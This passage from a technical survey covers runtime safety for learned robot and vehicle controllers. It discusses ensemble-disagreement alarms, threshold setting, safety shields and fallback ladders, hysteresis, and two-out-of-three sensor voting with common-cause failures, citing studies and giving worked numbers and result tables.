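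The router's uncertainty poorly predicted its mistakes on recorded drives that Wan and colleagues had held out of training, as the next table shows.

| Scene | Router identified the scene correctly | General expert chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 91.35% | 1.09% |
| Traffic sign | 90.45% | 6.04% |
| Emergency braking | 54.03% | 10.52% |
| Merging | 32.85% | 6.43% |
| Giving way | 2.87% | 6.70% |

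Some merging and emergency-braking scenes also contain traffic signs, so not all of those errors are real. The clearest failure is in the giving-way scenes. The router got 97% of them wrong but was uncertain enough to call the general expert in fewer than 7%. It chose the overtaking expert in 62% of them. Wan and colleagues point out that giving way made up only 3.2% of the training data, and that the car's single front camera cannot show a vehicle approaching from behind. The camera problem resembles the slippery floor, because the router lacked the information that would have made it uncertain.

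### Setting a threshold from false alarms

Most designers have few recordings of real failures, so they often set the threshold by deciding how many false alarms they can accept. Lee aimed for 0.05 false alarms per 60-second flight, or one in every 20 flights. At 30 decisions a second, a flight contains 1,800 decisions, so the acceptable rate is

0.05 / 1,800 ≈ 0.000028

or about 2.8 in 100,000 decisions. The obvious method is to record the disagreement on ordinary flights and choose the value that only this fraction of decisions exceeds.

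That fraction is one decision in 36,000, so 20 minutes of flight would contain only one such decision on average. Consecutive values are also strongly correlated, because the camera's view barely changes in a thirtieth of a second. A single odd-looking tree may produce a run of 30 high values, which amount to one event. The flight therefore provides far fewer independent observations than decisions.

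Lee's tested system instead set its threshold using the highest disagreement in each of 360 validation flights. If false alarms arrive at random at an average rate of 0.05 per flight, about 95% of flights have none. For 60-second flights, the threshold is then roughly the 95th percentile of the flight maxima. About 18 of the 360 flights exceed it, which is a much firmer basis for a threshold than one or two extreme decisions.

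Römer and colleagues set their thresholds by conformal prediction from 20 successful runs per task in simulation and 10 on a real robot. With so few runs, the method cannot guarantee a very low false alarm rate. Even if the threshold is the highest value in 20 runs, a new successful run has up to a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding it. With 10 runs, the chance is up to 1 in 11.

Abouelazm and colleagues use a moving threshold. Their simulated car gets advice from an expert controller when its uncertainty exceeds a chosen percentile of recent values. This suits training, when the typical level of uncertainty changes. It would be risky in a safety monitor, because after an hour of high uncertainty in snow, the threshold would have risen and the alarm would stop.

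None of these methods controls how many dangers the alarm misses. The alarm on the slippery floor had an acceptable false-alarm rate but failed to detect the change.

### Tests on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers usually evaluate a detector of unfamiliar inputs by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar input higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. *probly* (2026) found that deep ensembles clearly beat a single network at this task on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

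Ensembles can also work well in robotics when unfamiliar inputs differ greatly from the training data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot whose language model sometimes proposed impossible actions, such as picking up a table. An ensemble estimated how likely each proposed action was to succeed. The variance of its estimates was about ten times as large for impossible actions as for those it had trained on, so a threshold could easily separate the two. The thresholds still had to differ between skills, from 0.06 for pushing to 0.12 for placing.

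Results on road scenes are much weaker. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs*, Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner (2025) tried to detect objects that the networks had not been trained on, such as rubbish bins and placards. The deep ensemble reached an AUROC of 73.03%, only slightly better than a single network's 70.41%. When the threshold was low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar points, the ensemble also flagged 76.48% of the familiar ones. A method that models the distribution of the network's internal features for each known class reached an AUROC of 91.06% and flagged 40.14% of the familiar points at the same detection rate.

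The ensemble was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it was scored by the entropy of its average prediction, which mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. In one scene it missed a placard completely but flagged the edge between the pavement and the plants, where even a well-trained network cannot be sure which class a point belongs to. Subtracting the average of each network's entropy might have removed some of these false alarms, but Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner argue that this correction is not well defined for inputs outside the training data.

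Distance from the training data also affects how well disagreement predicts errors. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested five networks that predict what a robot's camera will show next. In situations like those in the training data, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the prediction error. When the robot acted at random and reached less familiar situations, the correlation was 0.027, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is a problem for a fallback that relies on disagreement, because the signal matters most in unfamiliar situations.

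An unfamiliar input does not always lead to a failure, so a robot that stops whenever something new, such as a piece of fruit, appears in the background will often stop unnecessarily. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) therefore distinguishes unfamiliar scenes in which the robot succeeds from actual failures. It found failures harder to detect from a controller's outputs than from its inputs.

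Römer and colleagues got better results by measuring disagreement between outputs, in this case the velocity fields of two controllers. They compared this measure with several other detectors using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs not flagged. Disagreement scored 72% across simulated and real tasks, 8 percentage points above the next best method. It left 81% of successful runs unflagged, compared with 58% and 54% for two detectors of unfamiliar inputs. If the 72% and the 81% cover the same runs, it missed more than a third of the failures.

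On the real robot, increasing the number of controllers from two to four raised balanced accuracy from 73% to 78%, but it also raised the extra computing time per decision from 89 to 251 milliseconds. A robot arm that plans a sequence of movements at once may be able to wait a quarter of a second, but Lee's drone makes seven or eight decisions in that time.

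## How should disagreement affect the shield?

Even with a calibrated disagreement score, a designer has to decide what the machine should do when the score is high. Some systems hand control to a backup, and others give a rule-based expert more weight. A designer can also shrink the set of states that the shield treats as safe when the score is high, or use the score to choose how strong a fallback to use while a separate shield checks every command.

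### Handing over control

The simplest design has one threshold, χ (chi). If disagreement exceeds χ, the backup controller acts, and otherwise the learned controller does.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, used a version of this rule to protect a simulated machine during training. A teacher, which is a controller that already does the task well, shows the learner what to do. The learner controls the machine for part of the time, and the teacher labels the states it reaches with the right command. The learner can then practise recovering from its own mistakes, but it may crash while doing so. Menda and colleagues therefore let the learner, an ensemble, act only if two conditions hold:

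variance of the ensemble's proposed commands ≤ χ

(average proposed command − teacher's command)² ≤ τ

They compared the two conditions on a simulated pendulum, with thresholds set so that the learner could act in the same number of states under each. Under the variance condition, those states clustered around the training data. Under the other condition, they were scattered, often in dangerous regions, because the learner's command sometimes matched the teacher's by chance.

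In a second test, with a simulated running robot, the variance condition produced a better learner for the same loss in the joint performance of teacher and learner. Using both conditions together was more cautious than using either alone, and always improved joint performance. However, the score measured how far the robot ran, so it is only indirect evidence about safety.

The design assumes that unfamiliar states are risky, which is reasonable if the teacher normally keeps well away from danger. But Menda and colleagues point out that some tasks have bottlenecks, where the teacher must often pass close to danger. If a robot has driven through the same narrow doorway a thousand times, its learned experts will disagree little there, even though a small error would cause a collision.

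*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) applies a threshold of this kind to an electricity network. If uncertainty is too high, an optimiser with an explicit model of the network takes over from the learned controller. The researchers set the threshold using critical states, in which the learned controller does worse than a reference controller. For example, with 200 such states and an accepted miss rate of 5%, the threshold would lie just above the ten lowest uncertainty scores. This method limits missed dangers but not false alarms, which the thresholds in the previous section did limit. It also requires examples of those dangers.

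### Giving a rule-based expert more weight

The highway system of Liu and colleagues, introduced in the first section, shifts weight between experts instead of handing over control. The router's weights determine how many candidate plans come from each expert. The rule-based expert combines the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets acceleration from the car's speed and the gap ahead, with MOBIL, a rule for deciding when to change lanes.

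During training, the router learns to match these target weights:

target weights = (1 − s) × observed shares + s × (all weight on the rule-based expert)

Each expert's observed share is the percentage of the best plans that came from it. The number s rises from 0 to 1 as uncertainty grows. If the rule-based expert supplied 20% of the best plans and s is 0.6, its target weight is 0.4 × 20% + 60% = 68%.

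The uncertainty score measures how widely the best plans from the previous step differ. Two equally weighted, clearly separate groups of plans score about 0.69, even if one group safely overtakes and the other safely follows. The router may therefore shift weight to the rules when nothing is wrong.

The system then simulates every candidate plan in its learned traffic model. It discards plans whose predicted safety cost exceeds a limit and ranks the rest by predicted reward. The next table shows the percentage of collision-free runs out of 100 simulated at each traffic density.

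| Controller | Low density | Medium density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 100% | 97.8% | 91.6% |
| SafeDreamer, the best purely learned controller | 91.2% | 85.0% | 78.5% |
| IDM and MOBIL alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Removing the rule-based expert from the mixture lowered the collision-free rate at medium density from 97.8% to 85.4%, and replacing the router with equal weights lowered it to 89.2%. But in dense traffic, the rule-based expert alone never crashed, while the mixture crashed in about one run in twelve.

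The comparison favours the rules, because the surrounding cars also followed IDM and MOBIL, with randomly varied settings. Real drivers are less predictable. Liu and colleagues don't report a reward for the rules alone, so the table doesn't show how much performance would be lost by using only the rules.

### Why extra weight is not an override

The car is again travelling at 10 m/s, 15 metres from an obstacle. A rule-based expert proposes full braking at 6 m/s², a learned expert proposes accelerating at 1 m/s², and the system averages them with 60% of the weight on the rules, so the car brakes at 3.2 m/s². If it keeps braking at that rate, it needs 15.6 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at 2 m/s, whereas full braking would have stopped it in time.

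The mixture of Liu and colleagues chooses among whole plans, which avoids this kind of averaging but has a similar weakness. Even when 68% of the candidates come from the rules, it can choose a dangerous learned plan if the traffic model underestimates that plan's cost. The same model can also wrongly discard the rule-based plans.

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) argue in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* that no finite penalty for predicted collisions can stop a badly calibrated model from ranking an unsafe action first. Suppose the penalty is 100 times the predicted probability of a collision. If the model assigns a collision probability of 0.001 to a plan that will certainly crash, the penalty is only 0.1, and a small gain in progress can outweigh it.

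With an override, the shield removes every command that fails its check, and the learned score is used only to choose among the rest. Every executed command has therefore passed the check, however bad the learned parts are. A guarantee for the mixture would have to cover the router, the traffic model and the cost predictions, all of which are learned. The mixture's 91.6% is a test result from one simulator, and retraining any of those parts could change it.

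### Shrinking the set of safe states

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, add disagreement to the definition of failure. Their system, UNISafe, extends the latent safety filter described earlier, which uses a learned world model to predict whether a robot can still avoid failure. The safety margin becomes

margin = min { ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

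Here ℓ(z) is the failure classifier's output for the latent state z, u is the disagreement between networks that predict the next latent state, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive scaling constant. If u exceeds ε, the margin is negative, so the state counts as a failure even if the classifier labels it safe.

The filter calculates its value function V from this margin, so V is also negative in familiar states from which the robot can no longer avoid unfamiliar ones. As before, a learned safety policy takes over if V is too low in the predicted next state. Unlike a simple handover, this filter can intervene before disagreement rises, if the model predicts the rise.

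Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε by conformal prediction on familiar recordings, which limits false alarms. In a simulated car test whose training data contained no failures, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states with the calibrated ε but only 43% when they raised it by 0.3.

In their main simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions.

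| Filter | Success without failure | Failure | Ran out of time | Commands replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Known failures and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| The same, with plain variance as the measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

A filter that also used disagreement had a third fewer failures than the filter for known failures alone, but it replaced more than a third of all commands. The plain variance between the networks also responded to ordinary randomness, so a filter based on it stopped many runs that could have succeeded. Seo and colleagues say their statistical guarantee covers the detection of unfamiliar predictions, not the safety of the whole robot.

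UNISafe can still fail when the networks agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car, then added a slippery region where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The car hit an obstacle while running UNISafe, and the networks' disagreement stayed below the threshold until the collision.

Cao and Bansal therefore use the prediction error, which is the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one it infers from the next observation. Adaptive conformal inference turns recent errors into a radius q, up to a calibrated maximum. The filter then uses the worst value within that radius:

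cautious V = lowest V(z) for any z within q of the predicted next state

When predictions are accurate, q is small and the filter rarely intervenes. In the slippery region, the prediction error rose sharply and q grew, so the safety policy took over early enough to steer around the obstacle.

In another simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When the world model received delayed images or the wrong time step, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled, because it treats unfamiliar states as unsafe. The error-based filter had the highest success rate. On a real arm with delayed images, it rescued twice as many failing runs as the next best method, although the test had only 20 such runs.

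If the car meets ice just before an obstacle, q may grow too late, because the error appears only once the car is on the ice. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and give no formal safety guarantee.

### Choosing a fallback below a permanent shield

The shield of Zhong and colleagues contains no learned parts and checks every command. In each decision, a robot generates up to 16 candidate action sequences. A learned world model scores them for progress, risk and uncertainty, and the shield applies eight fixed checks. The robot executes the best-scoring candidate that passes all of them. If none passes, it works through a ladder of fallbacks:

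1. Brake to a stop with a manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.
2. Reverse briefly to the last state that had an acceptable candidate.
3. Generate more candidates over a shorter time horizon.
4. Ask a human operator to take over.

As in model predictive shielding, one check is that the robot could still complete the verified stop after the command. This stop, the first step of the ladder, is therefore always available if the shield's model is valid.

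In this system, disagreement lowers a candidate's score and helps determine whether the robot uses the learned ranking at all, but it does not start the ladder. Lee uses disagreement more directly to choose the fallback. The drone flies at the commanded speed when disagreement is low. As disagreement rises, the software gradually reduces the speed, but to no less than half the commanded speed. Above a critical level, the drone brakes to a hover. The shield with the 15-second memory checks the commands at every level of disagreement.

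Zhong and colleagues tested the shield and the ranking separately in 600 simulated manipulation runs per configuration.

| Configuration | Success | Collision | Stuck | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| One-step collision check | 53% | 11% | 14% | 6% |
| Full shield | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Learned ranking, no shield | 59% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| Full shield and learned ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

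The shield reduced collisions the most, while the ranking mainly helped the robot finish its task. Adding the ranking to the shield raised success by 7 percentage points, which is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.014). Adding the shield to the ranking raised success by only 3 points, which could well be chance, but it cut runs with a collision from about 54 to 18.

The robot still collided in 3% of runs with the full system. Zhong and colleagues say their guarantee would not cover a transparent obstacle that the depth sensor misses, or a person who steps into the robot's path after the check.

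### Does the shield need to run all the time?

A designer could run the shield only when the learned experts disagree. As a hypothetical example, suppose a learned controller makes 100,000 proposals, 1% of which are unsafe. Disagreement flags 70% of the unsafe proposals, and the shield corrects 95% of the unsafe proposals it checks.

If the shield runs only when disagreement is high, it checks 700 of the 1,000 unsafe proposals and corrects 665. The other 35 get through, along with the 300 it never checked, so the failure rate is 0.335%. Those 300 would get through even if the shield were perfect. If the shield always runs, it checks all 1,000 and misses 50, so the failure rate falls to 0.05%.

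The conditional shield has the advantage of intervening less often when nothing is wrong. Suppose the experts also disagree on 5% of safe proposals, and the shield wrongly rejects 2% of the safe proposals it checks. A permanent shield then makes 1,980 needless interventions, compared with 99 for a conditional one. This difference could matter if each intervention were an emergency stop on a motorway. If the shield only adjusts the speed slightly, preventing 285 unsafe commands probably justifies the 1,881 extra interventions.

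Computing time is a weaker argument for a conditional shield. Zhong and colleagues found that, on the robot's own computer, the shield took 14 milliseconds and a complete decision with the learned ranking took a median of 590 milliseconds. Their shield does not wait for the ranking, so if the ranking is late or missing, the robot continues with unranked proposals that the shield still checks.

Disagreement can also add protection to a permanent shield. If it flagged 70% of the 50 unsafe commands that the shield missed, and the backup handled all of those safely, 15 failures would remain. This assumes that the shield and the disagreement signal miss dangers independently, which would not be true if fog blinded both the depth sensor and the experts' cameras.

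### When the alarm comes too late

A handover is useful only while the backup can still succeed. At 10 m/s, the car in the earlier examples must start braking at least 10.3 metres from an obstacle to keep its 2-metre margin. If its experts begin to disagree at 12 metres, and the alarm requires 0.3 seconds of high disagreement to filter out noise, braking starts at 9 metres, too late to keep the margin. At 20 m/s the car would need 33 metres to stop, so an alarm that began at 12 metres would be too late for it to stop before the obstacle.

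*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on learned control of radio networks, uses three nested sets to describe the problem. The largest contains all states within the permitted limits. Inside it are the recoverable states, from which the backup can return the system to normal without crossing those limits. The smallest contains the states in which the monitor does not intervene. If the monitor intervenes only after the system has left the recoverable set, it is too late, even if no limit has yet been crossed.

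The backup's physical limits determine how early the shield must switch to it. *Learning When to Act* (2026) sets its switching angle below the angle at which the backup would demand more force than the motors can produce. For example, if a backup pushes with 50 newtons per radian of tilt and the motors can produce at most 10 newtons, the backup reaches its limit at 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). The shield must switch before then.

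A combined rule should therefore hand over control if either condition holds:

disagreement exceeds its threshold

or the backup could no longer keep the machine safe after the proposed command

Any safety proof depends on the second condition, the model predictive shielding check from an earlier section. Disagreement can make the handover earlier but never later.

A machine with several backup controllers can use another if it loses one. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates several fallback controllers in parallel to find those that would still satisfy the safety constraints. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (Ju, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives humanoid robots two controllers for a failing somersault: an abort controller that tries to land the robot on its feet, and a protective controller that makes it fall in a way that spares its head and hands.

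Fifty times a second, two neural networks estimate the probabilities that the flip and the abort can each avoid a fall over the next second. The robot continues the flip if the flip's probability is above 20%. Otherwise, it aborts if the abort's probability is above 87% and falls protectively if not. The flip's threshold is low because the researchers wanted to interrupt at most 1% of flips that would have succeeded.

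| Backup in simulated front flips | Completed flips | Falls | Head hits the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 37.9% | 27.7% |
| Abort only | 59.6% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Protective fall only | 59.6% | 40.4% | 2.0% |
| Both | 59.6% | 26.1% | 1.6% |

The robot fell more often with both backups than with the abort alone, but it hit its head less often because a failed abort leads to an uncontrolled fall. Which setup is better depends on how much worse a head impact is than an ordinary fall.

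The networks gave an average warning of 0.42 seconds, compared with 0.21 to 0.32 seconds for earlier predictors that Ju and colleagues retrained to predict only whether the flip would end in a fall. On a real robot, the selected controller achieved its aim in 15 of 18 side flips. The method has not been proven to work, because it relies on learned estimates of whether each controller can still succeed.

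### Giving control back

A single disagreement threshold can cause chatter, the rapid switching described earlier. Suppose successive disagreement readings are 0.8, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.7 and 0.5. With one threshold at 1.0, control switches six times. If the backup takes over above 1.0 but returns control only below 0.6, control switches twice. Control engineers call this gap between thresholds hysteresis.

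*LazyDAgger* (2021) uses hysteresis to decide when a robot learning from a supervisor should switch control. The robot hands over when a network predicts a large difference between its command and the supervisor's, and resumes only when the actual difference is small. In simulation, LazyDAgger switched far less often than the other methods compared. As *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) explains, the robot can measure the difference directly while the supervisor is in control. That measurement is less useful when the backup is an emergency brake, because a good learned controller will often disagree with a command to brake fully.

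Another remedy is a minimum holding time. Rapid switching can make a machine unstable even if each controller would stabilise it alone, because the effects of one switch may not fade before the next. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) calculates minimum holding times for switching between learning-based and fallback controllers, and bounds the errors that come from not knowing the machine exactly. For a safety shield, a holding time should delay only the return to the learned controller. If that controller has just resumed and proposes an unsafe command, the fallback must take over immediately.

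Lee's drone has a short delay of this kind. The score that triggers its fallback rises immediately with disagreement but falls by at most a tenth of its current value per decision. If disagreement jumps to twice the critical level and then drops to zero, the score takes seven decisions, or about 0.23 seconds, to fall below that level. The delay smooths out flicker between camera frames, but the drone could still stop and start every few seconds.

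A shield can also stop a machine from ever resuming its task. A hovering drone's view barely changes, so its forecasts may keep disagreeing. Lee therefore lets the drone turn on the spot, since a new view may reduce the disagreement. In Cao and Bansal's simulation, the safety policy moved the arm away from the vase until it was safe to return control. Some runs still timed out because the task controller had not been trained to continue from the positions where the safety policy left the arm.

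*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) limits switching directly by allowing the original controller at most m actions. The fallback controller supplies the rest, in at most m + 1 unbroken sequences. If m is 10, control can switch at most 20 times, and the fallback controller has to finish the task once the original controller has used its ten actions.

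## When does a vote between redundant systems catch an error?

When two systems give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A third system can break the tie. For example, a car with a camera, a radar and a lidar might brake if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. Engineers call this two-out-of-three voting.

A two-out-of-three vote protects against two opposite errors, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call misses and ghosts. A miss is a real danger that a system overlooks, and a ghost is a danger that a system reports but that isn't there. If one detection were enough to trigger the brakes, a ghost in any sensor would cause an emergency stop. If braking required all three, a single miss would prevent a necessary stop. When two detections are required, a single error can neither cause a false stop nor prevent a necessary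 one.

### The error rate of a vote

Suppose each of the three systems is wrong with probability e, and they fail independently. The vote fails if exactly two are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³

If each system fails once in 1,000 encounters, the vote fails about 3 times in a million.

Voting could also make safety easier to demonstrate. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) cites an estimate that showing directly that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers would take hundreds of millions to billions of test kilometres. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes only a few thousand trials to measure, so developers would rather test the three systems separately and calculate the combined failure rate. But the calculation is valid only if the systems fail independently.

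### Why trajectories need a different rule

Three systems that each propose a trajectory may give three different answers, with no majority. For a single number, such as a distance, the median can serve as the vote. A trajectory combines several numbers, and taking the median of each can turn safe plans into an unsafe one. Suppose there is an obstacle ahead and all three systems propose safe plans. The first plan passes 2 metres to the left of the obstacle at 10 m/s, the second passes 2 metres to the right at the same speed, and the third stays in the middle and stops. The median position is the middle and the median speed is 10 m/s, so a car that followed the medians would drive into the obstacle.

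Mobileye calls its solution Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The Primary proposes a trajectory, or an estimate of where the lane runs. The Guardian only checks whether that proposal is valid. If the Guardian rejects it, the car follows the Fallback, which in this design is another complete driving system rather than a simple backup controller.

For a braking decision, this gives the same result as a majority vote. In Mobileye's example, a camera is the Primary, a radar is the Guardian and a lidar is the Fallback. If the camera and radar agree, the car does what they indicate. If they disagree, the car follows the lidar, which necessarily matches one of them.

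For other decisions, the arrangement can fail in three ways:

- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts its proposal, with probability e².
- The Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects its proposal, and the Fallback is wrong too, with probability e²(1 − e).
- The Primary is right, the Guardian rejects its proposal anyway, and the Fallback is wrong, with probability e²(1 − e).

These add up to 3e² − 2e³, the same as for the vote. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state more generally in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* that the error shrinks with the square of e if the three failure probabilities are independent.

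The formula assumes that the Guardian errs as often on bad proposals as on good ones. A Guardian's overall accuracy is a poor measure of the protection it gives, because bad proposals are rare. If the Primary fails once in 1,000 times, a Guardian could be right 99.9% of the time and still accept half of the bad proposals. The car would then follow a bad proposal 5 times in 10,000, half as often as with no Guardian.

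Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also explain why they don't feed data from all the sensors into one large network. In their toy model, each of three sensors has an independent error rate of e, but the camera is much harder to learn from than the radar and lidar. If a separate network is trained for each sensor and the three vote, they easily reach an error of around e². A single network trained on all three inputs stays stuck at an error of e for about 1/e times as long as it would take to learn from the camera alone. If e is 0.001, that is a thousand times as long. The radar and lidar already give the right answer in nearly every training example, so training does little to teach the network to use the camera.

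### What a shared cause does to the error rate

Now suppose that 10% of each system's failures have one common cause, such as dense fog, which makes all three fail together. This happens with probability 0.1 × 0.001, or 100 in a million. The other 90% of failures are still independent and make the vote fail only about 2.4 more times in a million. The vote therefore fails about 102 times in a million, 34 times as often as before.

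| Failure rate of each system | Failures with a common cause | Failures of the vote, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | none | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 13 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 102 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 501 |
| 1 in 10,000 | none | 0.03 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 10 |

Adding more systems hardly helps. If the same cause affects all of them, a three-out-of-five vote still fails about 100 times in a million. Primary-Guardian-Fallback does no better than the simple vote, because it fails whenever any two of its three parts are wrong.

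Failures can also be linked without always happening together. Suppose one encounter in ten is difficult, and each sensor independently misses 1% of the difficult pedestrians and none of the others. Each sensor still has an overall failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but the vote fails about 30 times in a million, instead of 3 if all failures were independent. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) compares a model that treats sensor errors as independent with one that allows for dependence, and says developers must either verify that the systems are independent or account for the dependence in their statistics.

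### BMW's Level 3 system

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. At Level 3, the driver may look away from the road but must take over when asked. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind the system's approval, with illustrative numbers rather than the real car's.

In one example, three sensors face 1,000 representative pedestrian encounters and miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. A sensor with no misses in 1,000 encounters could still fail in the next one, so Werling and colleagues estimate each failure rate as

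(misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)

This gives estimated failure probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002 for the three systems. If the failures are independent, a two-out-of-three vote fails about 1.1 times in 100,000. Engineers who tested only the complete system would need about 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate, a hundred times as many.

However, 1,000 encounters are far too few to check whether the sensors' errors are independent. Suppose all three sensors missed the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters. The vote would fail at least nine times as often as predicted, but the test would have a 90% chance of containing no such case.

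In the real car, a comfort channel plans the driving using the combined data from all the sensors. The system also calculates separate safety constraints from each sensor channel's data. If the car's current state violates at least two of them, the system switches to a safe fallback trajectory. The vote is therefore on a yes-or-no question, which avoids the problem of voting on trajectories.

In a simplified version, each channel checks a stopping distance much like the one in RSS, and the car brakes when the second channel requests it. The vote therefore triggers braking at the median of the three channels' distances. A car travelling at 60 km/h that takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 28 metres to stop. If the channels detect a stationary vehicle at 60, 25 and 15 metres, the vote triggers braking at 25 metres and the car hits the vehicle at 24 km/h. Waiting for the third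 channel would raise the impact speed to 49 km/h. Werling and colleagues model detection distance as a continuous quantity because a late detection can still prevent injuries.

Werling and colleagues list several ways redundant parts can fail together. Radar and lidar may both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and lengthens the braking distance, so a model that treats the two as unrelated could underestimate the risk. To make the channels more independent, the framework uses different kinds of sensor and trains their networks on separate data. It also estimates failure rates separately for each scenario, such as a stationary obstacle. Standard models, like the one in the table, assume that a fixed share of failures have a common cause, but Werling and colleagues point out that such failures are too rare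 to estimate the share easily.

In one of their worked examples, a vehicle blocks part of the lane, and the simulated risk of injury is about ten times the limit for the whole system. They trace most of this risk to speed, a factor common to all three channels. At higher speeds, all three detect the vehicle later, and the car takes longer to stop. The remedy is to limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane, which helps all three channels.

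The voter must also be much more reliable than the systems it compares. If it failed once in 100,000 decisions, it would cause about three times as many failures as simultaneous errors in at least two of three independent systems that each err once in 1,000 decisions. BMW's framework keeps the voter simple enough for engineers to test every line and branch of its code. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that voting and handover logic can introduce failures, a risk that research on safety algorithms tends to neglect.

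### The Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines a vote between learned networks with a separate alarm for unfamiliar scenes. Several networks, using different sensors, each produce a list of nearby objects. A function monitor compares the lists only within a safe zone, calculated from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size, because a mismatch over a distant parked car could otherwise trigger an alarm. If one network's list differs too much from the others, a voter excludes it and the system combines the rest.

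The vote doesn't help if all the networks misread something they have never seen, which may happen when they share training data. An anomaly monitor therefore checks for scenes unlike the training data. When it finds one, the design switches to a fallback that doesn't use learning. The fallback groups lidar points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians.

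Aslam and colleagues tested the two monitors separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. To test the function monitor, they stuck a poster of a car on a box and put the box in the road. The camera network classified it as a truck, while the lidar network didn't recognise a vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the function monitor detected the mismatch and triggered an emergency stop.

To test the anomaly monitor, a person lay on the ground in the car's path. The monitor flagged the unusual posture and the car made an emergency stop. After the researchers retrained the network on the recording, it recognised the person as a pedestrian and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. The car's ordinary driving system was then responsible for avoiding the person.

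The tests show that the alarms work in two staged scenes. They don't show that the voter picks the right network, because only two networks were running and neither could outvote the other. Aslam and colleagues also say they have not yet validated the switch to the geometric fallback. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, raised the problem of what to do when two redundant systems disagree. They prefer a simpler supervisor of a different design, which can bring the car to a safe state. An emergency stop is reasonable in a car park, but they note that stopping can be dangerous in a tunnel or the fast lane of a motorway.

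### The Safety Shell

*The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that runs several complete driving channels, each with its own perception and planner, to avoid unnecessary stops. The Cage combines the object lists of the networks that agree, whereas the Safety Shell chooses one channel to drive. It checks every channel's trajectory against every channel's picture of the surroundings. If a trajectory looks too risky in any of these pictures, the shell calculates how long the car could keep following it before emergency braking would come too late.

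In one simulation, the preferred channel placed a pedestrian too far from the road, while a second channel had the right position. The shell calculated that the car could wait another 1.6 seconds before emergency braking. The second channel could take over only when this margin fell to 1.5 seconds, so the preferred channel kept control and had a chance to correct itself. It had not done so a tenth of a second later, so the second channel took over and continued the journey. The shell triggers emergency braking only if no other channel has a safe plan and at most 0.4 seconds remain.

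Ruling out a trajectory when any one channel detects a danger is stricter than a majority vote. If three independent channels each had a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, all three would miss the same danger only once in a billion times. The drawback is that a false detection, or ghost, in any channel can also rule out a trajectory. The channel may correct the error during the waiting time, and a full planner may be able to steer around the ghost. In simulated tests with a ghost pedestrian, the Safety Shell completed every journey, while a monitor that could only brake to a stop completed none.

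The next table gives results for simulated pedestrians or vehicles that some of the channels failed to detect.

| Design | Collisions, one channel blind | Collisions, two channels blind | Journeys completed, one / two blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 100% | 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Second perception system, emergency braking | 0% | 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Three perception systems, one planner, RSS limits | 0% | 0% | 50% / 50% |
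| Safety Shell with two channels | 0% | 100% | 100% / 0% |
| Safety Shell with three channels | 0% | 0% | 100% / 100% |

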